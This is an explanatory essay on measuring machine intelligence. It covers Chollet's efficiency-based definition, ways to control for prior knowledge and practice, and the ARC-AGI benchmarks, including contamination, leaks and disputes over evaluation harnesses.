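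Finally, intelligence may not be the same thing as efficiency in learning. Gurevich accepts that such efficiency is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the whole "sprawling intuitive notion" reduces to it. He also asked the computer scientist Leslie Valiant, who wondered what real-world phenomenon the model captures. Chollet had said from the start that his was not the "one true" definition, only one that should be useful for research. It does give some odd results. If an experienced surgeon and a novice both learn a new operation well enough, the surgeon may score lower for having known more beforehand. Chollet would say that the surgeon has more skill, not more intelligence. The formula also leaves out the amount of computation, so a system that needs a month to learn from five examples scores the same as one that needs a second. Chollet mentions computation, time, energy and risk as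 possible additions.

### Practical substitutes

A tester who can't calculate the terms of the formula can still control some of what they stand for.

| Method | What it controls | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that need only Core Knowledge | The knowledge people need for the test | Extra knowledge that a machine has |
| A fixed practice allowance | Experience during the test | Training before the test |
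| New variants of a known game | How far the test goes beyond earlier training | Whether the variant is harder for everyone |
| The same training for every model | Unequal practice at the task | Real differences that the training may hide |
| Little-documented domains | Knowledge from web text | Whether the domain is harder in itself |
| Human solving rates | Difficulty for people | Difficulty for machines |

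### Tasks that need only Core Knowledge

Chollet distinguishes three kinds of priors: reflexes and other links between the senses and the body, strategies for learning, and knowledge about the world. A test should not correct for learning strategies, because they are part of the intelligence it is meant to measure. It should control knowledge about the world, and the fairest level to assume is what people are born with. For this he relies on *Core Knowledge*, a theory from developmental psychology that describes four systems of innate assumptions:

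- **Objects and elementary physics.** Objects hold together, continue to exist, and affect each other only by contact.
- **Agents and goals.** Some objects have intentions and act efficiently to achieve their goals.
- **Numbers and elementary arithmetic.** People can compare, sort, add and subtract small quantities.
- **Elementary geometry and topology.** People have a sense of distance and direction, and of what is inside or outside something else.

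Psychologists have not settled the list. Spelke and Kinzler, whom Gurevich quotes, suggest a possible fifth system for social partners. A designer can still apply the idea by writing down everything a task assumes and removing whatever people have to learn. This excludes words, pictures of cats, and even arrows, since an arrow is a learned symbol. To show that a block moves to the right, the designer could draw it in two successive positions instead.

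This makes the test fairer to people from different backgrounds, but it can't remove knowledge from a machine that has trained on similar puzzles. Chollet's rule is not to use such a test on systems with more extensive priors than it assumes. Taken literally, that would exclude every current language model, so the test needs other precautions.

### Practice allowances and game variants

A tester can control for experience by allowing every system the same number of examples, attempts or moves. It is more informative to score both systems and people at several points, for instance after 5, 20 and 100 practice rounds, because two systems that both end at 80% may have got there at very different speeds. Hours are a poor measure of experience because a computer can play thousands of games in the time a person needs for one.

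Testers must also account for what each system trained on. *The Animal-AI Environment* gives the example of two learning algorithms that train on different curricula before taking the same test. The difference between their success rates then reflects both the algorithms and the curricula. To compare only the algorithms, the tester has to train both on the same curriculum.

A practice allowance that begins on the day of the test doesn't limit earlier training. If the task is chess, a program that has already played a million games doesn't need the practice. The tester can reduce this advantage by changing the game. In Chess960, which Bobby Fischer introduced in 1996, players draw one of 960 starting positions at random, so memorised openings are of little use. But the pieces move almost exactly as before, and most other chess knowledge still applies. If the tester also changed how the knight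 moves or what counts as winning, much less of that knowledge would apply, and engineers would have to rewrite parts of a program like Deep Blue.

A tester who uses variants should therefore:

1. change rules that affect which moves are good, not just names or colours
2. keep the variant secret until the test, and forbid changes to the program by its developers afterwards
3. give the program and experienced human players the same number of practice games
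4. compare how much each loses at first and how quickly each recovers.

If human players do slightly worse on the variant at first but recover within ten games, while the program needs ten thousand, the variant's extra difficulty is unlikely to explain the program's slow recovery.

### The same training for every model

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) regard it as acceptable, or at least unavoidable, that developers train models on new tasks like those in the test, for instance by adding exam-style questions to the pre-training data. They compare this to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organisers didn't forbid such training, and other athletes took it up. The researchers similarly propose giving every language model the same additional training on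 the task before testing.

They tried this on 56 base models, which haven't had the later training that turns models into assistants. Newer models, from after November 2023, did better than older ones pre-trained with the same amount of computation. They then fine-tuned all 56 on the same data. For MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, they used about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests, and for GSM8K, the school mathematics set, about 600,000 mathematics problems. The table gives the gap between newer and older models in percentage points, with computation held equal.

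| Test | Newer models' lead | Gap after equal training |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| ARC Challenge, as multiple choice | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag, as multiple choice | 11.4 | 0.9 |

None of the remaining gaps was statistically significant. (ARC Challenge is a set of school science questions, unrelated to Chollet's ARC.)

The newer models' lead depended on how the questions were presented. Testers normally score ARC Challenge and HellaSwag by checking which answer the model rates as the most probable continuation of the question, without showing it a list of options. In that format, newer and older models differed by about one point or less. The lead appeared when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote the questions as multiple choice. On MMLU, it nearly disappeared when they removed the list of options. The newer models had apparently become better at answering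 multiple-choice questions without gaining much knowledge. Memorised test questions would not explain this pattern, because the questions had the same content in both formats.

The researchers also produced such a lead on purpose by fine-tuning copies of older models on the task data. The copies beat the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K. Training both groups further on the same data reduced the gap to 0.6 points on each test.

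However, equal scores after equal training don't prove equal ability. Practice on 600,000 mathematics problems could bring models of differing ability to a similar level, just as a year of drilling might bring a quick and a slow pupil to the same mark on an easy exam. To find out which model learns faster, a tester would also have to compare their scores after small amounts of training.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) extended the method to 61 models and 24 benchmarks in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. They used Kendall's $\tau$ to measure how well the benchmarks agreed on the ranking of the models. Kendall's $\tau$ is the share of pairs of models that two benchmarks put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average $\tau$ rose from 0.52 to 0.76 after equal training. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks then agreed on about 88% of pairs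 on average, up from 76%.

One would expect better agreement if unequal practice had distorted the original rankings. But the models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion weights, so the benchmarks may agree partly because they all rank large models above small ones. Zhang and colleagues also left out six benchmarks with fine-tuning anomalies, such as over 20% of the models failing to improve, which may make the method look more reliable than it is. The method required 1,464 fine-tuned models, and it doesn't work for benchmarks without training data or for commercial models that outsiders can't fine-tune.

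The choice of training data can also change the result. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned the same small model on 1,000 examples from different collections, and its accuracy on a mathematics test varied by over 16% depending on the collection. Their alternative needs only one solved example:

1. The model practises on the solved example by reinforcement learning until it is used to the format.
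2. It then answers the test questions many times without seeing the official answers. Training rewards responses that match its own most common answer to each question.

Several versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that developers had fine-tuned for mathematical reasoning led the original by an average of 27 points in published scores. The lead almost vanished after Wang and Heckel prepared all the models in this way. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which was trained on a stronger model's output, kept an advantage, so the procedure doesn't make all models score the same.

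To check whether practising on test questions merely fits a model to those questions, Wang and Heckel let models practise on half of the questions in one test and found nearly the same accuracy on the other half. This is evidence against fitting to particular questions, but the original model may still have memorised some of these public problems in pre-training, and practice may have brought the memories out.

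### Programming languages that few people use

A tester can choose a subject in which no model has had much practice, instead of giving every model more. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) uses five programming languages that people invented mostly as curiosities. Brainfuck has only eight commands, Befunge-98 programs run across a two-dimensional grid, and Whitespace programs consist of spaces, tabs and line breaks. Unlambda builds everything out of a few basic functions, and Shakespeare programs read like plays. GitHub lists about 685,000 projects under Python but 2,028 under Brainfuck and 11 under Shakespeare. All five languages can in principle express any program that Python can.

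The benchmark has 80 problems, from adding two numbers to classical algorithms. The models received documentation for each language, and a solution had to pass all six tests for its problem. Sharma and Chopra tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, using five prompting methods.

| Language | Best score of any model |
|---|---|
| Python and JavaScript | 100% |
| Befunge-98 | 11.2% |
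| Brainfuck | 6.2% |
| Shakespeare | 2.5% |
| Unlambda | 1.2% |
| Whitespace | 0% |

GPT-5.4 had the best result, solving 9 of 80 problems in Befunge-98 when it could run its program and correct it up to five times. Every problem solved was among the 20 easiest. Adding three solved examples to the instructions raised scores by only 0.8 points on average. The models date from March 2026 or earlier, so these scores may not hold for newer ones.

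Sharma and Chopra attribute the gap to a lack of training data, but the languages are also hard by design. Multiplying two numbers takes one symbol in Python and carefully arranged loops in Brainfuck. They reply that AI systems have solved olympiad problems and made mathematical discoveries, so difficulty alone should not lower their scores this much. But success on other very hard problems doesn't show that programming in Brainfuck is as easy as programming in Python. Sharma and Chopra concede that a firm conclusion would require a controlled experiment that varies the amount of training on an invented language of matched complexity.

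It would also help to give the documentation to programmers who have never used these languages. One of the researchers wrote solutions to most of the problems using only the documentation and the software that runs the programs. This shows that a person can do it, but not how many people could or how long they would need.

Obscurity may not protect the benchmark for long either. Sharma and Chopra argue that companies have no economic reason to train on such languages, but a popular benchmark would give them one, and a developer could generate unlimited practice problems by writing software that translates Python programs into Brainfuck. Sharma and Chopra plan to add at least 40 new private problems every six months, starting in November 2026, and more languages over time.

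### Difficulty measured on people

Sharma and Chopra graded their problems by expert judgement before running any model, so that a problem wouldn't count as hard just because models failed it. But experts can misjudge what others find difficult. A more direct method is to give each task to people who haven't practised it and record how many succeed.

The sample has to be large enough. With only ten people, the margin of error on a solving rate is about 30 percentage points, too wide to tell an easy task from a hard one. Nobody has to attempt every task, which also limits how much people practise along the way. The Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing, puts all the results on one scale. If $a_j$ is the ability of person $j$ and $b_i$ is the difficulty of task $i$, it assumes that

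$$P(j \text{ solves } i) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a_j - b_i)}}$$

If average ability is set at zero, a task that an average person has an 80% chance of solving has a difficulty of about −1.4. A 50% chance means a difficulty of 0, and a 20% chance means a difficulty of about 1.4.

The tester can then compare a model's results on familiar and new kinds of task that people find equally hard. If the model does worse on the new kind, the reason may be unrelated to learning. For example, the model may miss small details in a picture that people see at once. The tester can check this by giving the model the same tasks as written descriptions, provided the descriptions don't give away part of the solution.

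The rates also depend on who takes part. Puzzle enthusiasts will make the tasks look easy, and badly paid volunteers in a hurry will make them look hard, so the tester should publish how participants were chosen, what they were paid and how much time they had. A solving rate also doesn't show how much practice people needed. To compare people and machines as learners, the tester has to count their examples and attempts too, similarly to how ARC-AGI-3's scoring counts actions.

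## The ARC-AGI tests as a case of these defences in use

In the 2019 paper that contains his formula, Chollet also published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). He wanted a test that developers could not prepare for even if they knew its format. The original is now called ARC-AGI-1, where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence. ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 and ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, each in response to ways developers had got round the previous test.

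### The original tasks

An ARC task usually shows the test-taker about three pairs of coloured grids. The same unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The test-taker then gets a new first grid and has to work out the size of the second one and fill in each cell. In one possible task, the first grids contain green outlines of various shapes, and the second grids contain the same outlines filled with yellow. People need about 30 seconds for an average task, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize's paper on the latest test.

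Each ARC-AGI task has its own rule, so remembering the answer to one doesn't give the answer to another. Each task also comes with only a handful of examples, which is too few for ordinary statistical learning. The tasks assume only Core Knowledge, such as the idea of an object or of inside and outside.

Chollet made 1,000 tasks. He published 400 for training and another 400 for evaluation, and kept 200 private. ARC Prize later divided the private ones into 100 that only contest entries meet and 100 semi-private ones for testing commercial models. Chollet also listed the test's weaknesses:

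- He had not measured how far the evaluation tasks differed from the training tasks.
- Nobody had shown that a high score predicted anything else.
- A thousand tasks might be too few, with too many ideas in common, which would leave room for shortcuts.
- Answers were simply right or wrong, with no credit for a partial solution.
- His list of Core Knowledge might be wrong, or the tasks might represent it badly.

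The shortage of distinct ideas was the weakness that developers exploited first.

### Program search, test-time training and o3

In 2020, 913 teams entered a contest on Kaggle for a prize of $20,000. The winning program solved about 20% of the private tasks by brute force:

1. Its author wrote a library of grid operations, such as mirroring a grid, cutting out the largest object or filling enclosed areas.
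2. For each task, the program tried the operations one at a time and then in chains.
3. It kept any chain that turned the first grid into the second in every example.
4. It applied that chain to the new grid.

A library of 100 operations allows a million chains of three, which a computer can try quickly. As with ANALOGY, the programmer had decided beforehand what kinds of change to look for. The private tasks were new to the program, but about a fifth of them needed only ideas that a person could collect in advance. Programs that searched through chains of operations in this way dominated ARC for the next three years.

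The next large advance came in the ARC Prize 2024 contest, which drew 1,430 teams. The best published method, *test-time training*, reached 53.5% on the private tasks. It continues to train the model during the test. For each task, it hides one of the solved pairs, trains the model to predict it from the others, and repeats this on rotated, mirrored and recoloured copies. The model then fits that task a little better when it attempts the new grid. In Chollet's terms this is a legitimate use of experience, because the model learns from the examples that every test-taker receives.

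In December 2024 Chollet announced that an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had scored 75.7% on the semi-private tasks, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. OpenAI told him it had trained this version on 75% of the public training set, about 300 tasks. Chollet had not tested a version without that training, so he could not say how much the training had contributed to the scores.

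Critics objected to headlines that compared this score with those of people who had never seen an ARC task. Defenders replied that the training set exists for training and that contest entrants used it too. Training on it was allowed, and the hidden tasks had their own rules. But 300 solved examples can teach a model what kinds of rule to expect, which newcomers have to work out for themselves. The score was therefore weaker evidence of developer-aware generalization than it looked.

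OpenAI said that the o3 it released in April 2025 had not trained on ARC tasks, and this version scored 41% and 53% at its low and medium settings. The drop from the earlier score does not settle how much training on ARC tasks had helped, because the released o3 was also a different model, adapted for use in products, and used less computation than the one Chollet had tested. Any of these changes could account for much of the drop.

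### ARC-AGI-2 and the colour code

ARC-AGI-2 kept the grids but made the rules harder. A task may combine several rules, require steps in a certain order, or use shapes as symbols whose meaning the test-taker must infer. ARC Prize tried the tasks on more than 400 people without training. They took about 300 seconds per task on average, ten times as long as on the first test.

*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the 2025 contest attracted 15,154 entries from 1,455 teams, and that the best entry reached 24% on the private tasks at a cost of $0.20 per task. The winning team, from Nvidia, trained a small model on computer-generated tasks and added test-time training. Larger commercial models had already scored higher on the semi-private set. By the end of 2025, ARC Prize had verified scores of 37.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 54% for a system the company Poetiq built around another developer's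 model.

A year later, the best models had nearly reached the test's maximum score. In November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 95.8%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 94.2% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 93.8%. On ARC-AGI-1, ten models shared the top score of 98.5%. This exact tie suggests that they all fail the same faulty or ambiguous tasks, and that ARC-AGI-1 can no longer distinguish between the best models.

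ARC Prize does not think better reasoning explains all of this rise. A private set prevents developers from training on its tasks, but ARC-AGI-2's private tasks were similar in kind to more than a thousand public ones. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could exploit this similarity by having a model invent new grid tasks, solve them and check the solutions, then training it on the reasoning that worked. Because the checking is automatic, the cycle can produce millions of tasks, enough for dense sampling. ARC Prize believes this happened to both grid tests, "either incidentally or intentionally".

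ARC's published evidence is a line from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC's task files store each colour as a digit, and its software displays 3 as green and 6 as magenta. The test's instructions mentioned neither ARC nor any colours, so the model saw only grids of digits. It still wrote in its reasoning, "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid."

Nothing about the digit 6 suggests magenta, so the model must have recognised the format and learned the colour code from material about ARC. Such material is common on the public web, in the official files, contest entries and articles about the test, and a model could learn the code from it without practising on any generated tasks. Knowing the code also doesn't help to solve the tasks, because a rule such as "fill the outlines" works whatever the colours are called. The line shows that Gemini 3 had been exposed to ARC, but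 not how much that exposure raised its score, if at all.

Two experiments could help measure how much practice on similar tasks raises a model's score. A tester could replace the digits that represent the grid's colours with arbitrary letters and see whether accuracy falls. A fall would suggest that the model depends on the familiar format, though it might also mean that the model handles letters less well. A hidden set of tasks with new kinds of rule, which people find as hard as the existing ones, would be more informative. Comparing public and semi-private scores would not reveal practice on similar tasks.

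The 2025 contest provides a little evidence of how much practice helps. Its winners trained openly on generated tasks and still failed on three-quarters of the private set. Such practice is evidently not enough for a small model on a small budget, though it may help a large one more. ARC Prize concluded that hidden tasks would from then on have to differ in kind from anything published.

### Games without instructions

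ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small games. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't matter. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. A player might press a key, notice that a block has moved, discover that it stops at some walls and passes through others, and then find that the level ends when the block reaches a certain shape. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

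This format tests abilities that the grid puzzles could not, because the player must decide what to try, work out the rules from the results and guess the goal. A grid puzzle's examples contain everything the test-taker needs. The designers again allowed only Core Knowledge, so the games contain no letters, numbers, pictures of keys or green lights that mean "go". Each game has a four-character code, such as ls20, because a descriptive name might give away the goal.

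ARC Prize divided the games into three sets:

| Set | Games | Who meets them |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 25 | Anyone |
| Semi-private | 55 | Commercial models, through their companies' servers |
| Fully private | 55 | Contest entries and very few partners |

There are more than four hidden games for every public one, whereas ARC-AGI-2 had roughly ten public tasks for every private one. The public games are meant to show the format and deliberately omit many of the hidden games' mechanics, so practising on them should help less. There is some sign that this works. One entrant found that checks on the public games did not reliably predict a program's score on the hidden ones, according to ARC Prize's account of the first milestone in the 2026 contest.

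Each new game also had to differ from existing video games and from the rest of the collection. The designers treated two games in the collection as too similar if one program could solve both while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions joined together. This rule applies an idea from algorithmic information theory, since two games with much in common should share much of their solution.

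The threshold is lenient, however. Suppose the shortest solution to each of two games is 400 lines long. The rule rejects the pair only if a single program of 400 lines or fewer solves both. But any program that solves both must be at least 400 lines long, because it also solves each game alone. Read literally, the rule rejects only pairs where a solution to one game already solves the other. If the two solutions shared 300 lines, the joint program would need 500 lines, 37.5% fewer than the 800 needed for separate programs, and the pair would pass. The variety of the hidden games must therefore depend mainly on the designers' judgement.

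The designers also checked that luck was not enough to beat a level. Automated players made up to a million random moves in each game. Except on introductory levels, the designers wanted random play to succeed no more than once in 10,000 tries. In the game ls20, random play beats the first level once in 355 tries.

### Ten people per game

ARC Prize tested 414 candidate games on 486 members of the public in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game for the first time, without instructions, and a game qualified only if at least two of them finished every level. Participants received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they completed.

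The claim that "humans can solve 100%" of the games means only that at least two in ten people solved each one, not that a typical person solves them all. OpenAI estimated from the published records of play that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

The score depends on how many actions a player needs. Chollet's formula divides by experience, which nobody can calculate, but anyone can count moves in a game. For each level, let $h$ be the human baseline, roughly the median number of actions among the testers who finished the level, and let $a$ be the number the AI system took. The level's score is

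$$S = \min\left(1.15, \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

A system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level. One that takes ten times as many would get 1%, but ARC Prize stops a run at five times the human median to save money. Level 2 counts twice as much as level 1, level 3 three times as much, and so on. A cap prevents a system from making up for unfinished levels by being very efficient on the early ones.

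Suppose a game has six levels, and a system finishes the first with as many actions as the baseline, the second with twice as many and the third with four times as many, then gets stuck. Its score for the game is

$$\frac{1 \times 1 + 2 \times 0.25 + 3 \times 0.0625}{1+2+3+4+5+6} \approx 0.08$$

or 8%, although it finished half of the levels. A low score on ARC-AGI-3 can therefore hide a good deal of partial success. (The published formula assumes five levels per game, but the design rules require at least six.)

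Squaring the ratio penalises trial and error. In a preview contest in the summer of 2025, with three hidden games, the winning program scored 12.58% and the runner-up 6.71%. Both mostly searched through possible actions for a winning sequence. If the score had depended only on finishing, longer searches would have raised it.

Like any practice allowance, an action count doesn't include training before the test, and it doesn't include thinking either. The human baseline may also be generous. Testers earned money for finishing games, however many moves they took, and the median excludes everyone who failed the level.

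### ARC Prize's data rules

ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* requires every company whose models it tests to agree not to retain the test data. ARC Prize switches off web search during tests, because a search could send a hidden task to another company. Its donors include AI companies, but the policy gives them no access to the hidden tasks and no say in what it tests or when it publishes. Three outside academics review the policy, but not individual results. These are better terms than Epoch accepted for FrontierMath, whose sponsor owned most of the problems.

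ARC Prize admits that tasks may leak from the semi-private set over time, and relies on releasing a new test about once a year. It also watches the gap between scores on public and semi-private tasks. On ARC-AGI-1 the public tasks are easier, so if the gap narrows, the semi-private tasks may have leaked.

This check is harder to apply to the games, because ARC Prize's documents disagree about which set is easier. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the public games as easier for both people and machines, but the testing policy, as of November 2026, describes them as harder than the semi-private ones. If the semi-private games are easier, scores on them would be higher even without a leak, and a leak would widen the gap rather than narrow it. In the only published comparison, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. This supports the paper's description, but a difference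 of that size could easily be chance.

For submissions from outside researchers, the policy accepts a gap of up to 15 points on ARC-AGI-3, against 3 on ARC-AGI-2. With so few games it could hardly be stricter. If scores on individual games have a standard deviation of 35 points, the difference between an average over 25 games and one over 55 has a standard error of

$$35 \times \sqrt{\frac{1}{25} + \frac{1}{55}} \approx 8.4$$

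points, and a margin of error of about 17. Only a large leak would stand out.

ARC Prize doesn't follow every detail of its policy, which caps the cost of a test run at $10,000. All twelve published runs of GPT-6 Astra cost more, from about $17,000 to almost $50,000. Exceeding the cap did not make the scores less accurate, but if ARC Prize had stopped a rival's model at $10,000, the rival could fairly complain.

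### From 0.5% to 100% in eight months

Leading models did very poorly on ARC-AGI-3 when it came out. *ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6. A model would get that score if it finished only the first level in about six of the 55 games, as efficiently as the baseline. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* found that the next generation of models did no better. Scores then rose quickly. The table gives results on the semi-private games in 2026.

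| Date | Model | Score | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | Minimal |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | Minimal |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Minimal |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | Minimal |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Minimal ("Standard") |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | With OpenAI's memory features ("Provider Adapter") |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | Not stated |
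| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% | Not stated |
| November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.1% | Not stated |
| November | GPT-6.2 | 100% | Not stated |

ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports the result for Claude Opus 5, and its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports those for Astra. The scores from October onwards come from the results list on ARC Prize's website, which gives one score per model without listing the harness. The 99.95% it gives for GPT-6 is evidently the Provider Adapter score, so the later scores may come from similar conditions.

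Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The Next Web made the same mistake, then pointed out in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that the two scores came from different harnesses. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%. That is still a very large rise in two months, and memory features can't explain it.

Better models are one explanation. ARC Prize published examples of Astra's notes, in which the model invented a compact notation for each game's objects, rules and plans. In the Provider Adapter run at the highest effort setting, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that leading models play about as efficiently as people once they have understood a game. It had expected machines to need far more exploration than people, even in games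 they could finish.

The other explanation is practice on similar games. The preview games had been public since July 2025 and the full public set since March 2026, which gave developers time to invent thousands of games in the same format. *ARC-AGI-3* warns of this "domain-specific overfitting" and says the official leaderboard will discount it as far as possible. But ARC Prize can't see a company's training data, and its analysis of Astra does not discuss whether OpenAI trained the model on such games. No equivalent of the colour code has appeared in the published replays.

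Practice seems less likely to explain the whole result here than it did for the grid puzzles, because the hidden games use mechanics that the public ones lack. A developer would have to guess those mechanics or have the model practise on a range of games wide enough to include the hidden ones. A model that can handle almost any small turn-based game has a broader ability than one that can solve only puzzles it has practised, but it may still fail outside such games. ARC Prize itself says that the test has predictable rules and closed goals, and that Astra's result does not prove AGI.

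Leaks are a third possibility, and an increasingly likely one, because ARC Prize listed scores on the semi-private games for models from eight companies between July and November 2026. Comparing the leading models' scores on those games with their scores on the 55 fully private games, which aren't normally used to test commercial models, would help to rule out leaks. But ARC Prize could do this only once, because the companies would then see the private games too.

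ARC-AGI-3 can still tell weaker models apart. In October and November, new models from DeepSeek, Meta and Thinking Machines scored between 0.4% and 6% on it, although some of them did well on the grid puzzles. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. If these models also ran without memory features, the harness explains part of their gap with the leaders.

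### Solutions written into the harness

A harness can contain anything from a neutral message format to the complete solution. To demonstrate the extreme case, ARC Prize released one that scores 100% on the public games by replaying moves that people had recorded. That score is clearly not evidence of intelligence, but it is harder to judge scores from harnesses that supply only part of the solution.

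ARC Prize also had researchers build harnesses while they could see only three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on the rest. One harness, from a team at Duke University, let the model write and run Python code to search its record of past moves. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, tr87, but left it at 0% on another, bp35. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that engineering aimed at familiar games does not carry over to unfamiliar ones. The example only partly supports this, because neither game was among the three the researchers had worked with, and the harness still helped on tr87.

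The elaborate approach has also had mixed results in the 2026 contest, which uses hidden games. According to ARC Prize, one entry that won a milestone prize scored best with all its additional machinery switched off.

Strands Agents makes open-source software for building agents, so it has an interest in showing that harnesses matter. It announced that Claude Opus 5 had scored 99.95% with this software, compared with the model's official score of 30.16%. ARC Prize did not verify the result. Strands Agents presumably ran the public games, since outsiders can't obtain the hidden ones, and ARC Prize does not regard scores on the public games as evidence of progress towards AGI.

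### Memory between moves

The dispute that changed ARC Prize's practice was about settings that contained no knowledge of the games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) examines why GPT-5.6 Sol had done so badly.

The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, leaving it only its earlier moves and the short notes it had written with them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with *compaction*, in which the model continues from a summary when the record gets too long. With both changes, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text.

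ARC Prize then tested Astra on the semi-private games with both its Standard harness and the Provider Adapter. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning and uses compaction.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
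| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The lowest score with the adapter is 34 points above the best score without it. Where the model found a solution with both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter and took less than a third of the time. The Standard scores look noisier, since the model scored twice as high with no reasoning effort as with low effort. ARC Prize runs each setting only once, so nobody knows how much these figures would vary between runs. The six adapter scores are all within 3.2 points of one another, so picking the best one makes little difference.

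### Whether harnesses should count

ARC Prize at first excluded all special harnesses from its official scores because it wanted to treat a model like a person who walks into the testing centre with no advice and no tools. If engineers study the games and write down strategies for the model, the result partly measures the engineers. A common interface also lets readers compare results across companies, and ARC Prize argues that a truly general system should need only a simple interface.

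The comparison with people can also support OpenAI's position, because human testers are not made to forget their thoughts after every move. OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning, as they do in ChatGPT and Codex, so the official harness tested the model under conditions that few customers encounter. A low score under those conditions could lead readers to underestimate what the model can do in practice, which is more dangerous than overestimating it for anyone judging risks.

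Chollet now applies much the same rule. According to The Decoder, he rules out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings that any customer can use and that the company did not create for this test. He concedes that companies will then use different settings, but thinks this is acceptable if everyone reports the settings and the cost clearly.

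Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports critics' objection that the adapter is proprietary software that rival developers can't use. That matters for comparisons between companies, but it doesn't mean that the adapter contains help with the games, and rivals can build their own memory features. A more serious problem is that ARC Prize can't see the preserved reasoning, so outsiders can't check what the model carries from one move to the next. OpenAI also chose which settings to recommend after seeing how they affected this benchmark. But there were only two settings, both already in its products, so OpenAI had little chance to pick ones that had scored well by luck, and later results on hidden games confirmed the gain.

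Two criteria help to classify a harness: whether its makers finalised it before they studied the tasks, and whether it works unchanged for other purposes. OpenAI's settings meet both criteria, and the program that replays human moves meets neither. Duke's code tool falls in between, because searching one's own history is useful almost anywhere, but the team developed it on three of the games.

Harnesses also affect scores on benchmarks other than games. Epoch AI found that switching the harness changed scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking. In the last six months that OpenAI preferred this benchmark, the best published score rose by only six points, so changing the harness could affect a score more than half a year of progress did. As with games, some of the difference comes from general features, such as how the harness shows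 files to the model, and some may come from instructions refined on the benchmark's own tasks.

ARC Prize now reports both kinds of score and labels each one. Astra scored 62.7% under the equal conditions used to compare models, and 99.9% with its normal memory.
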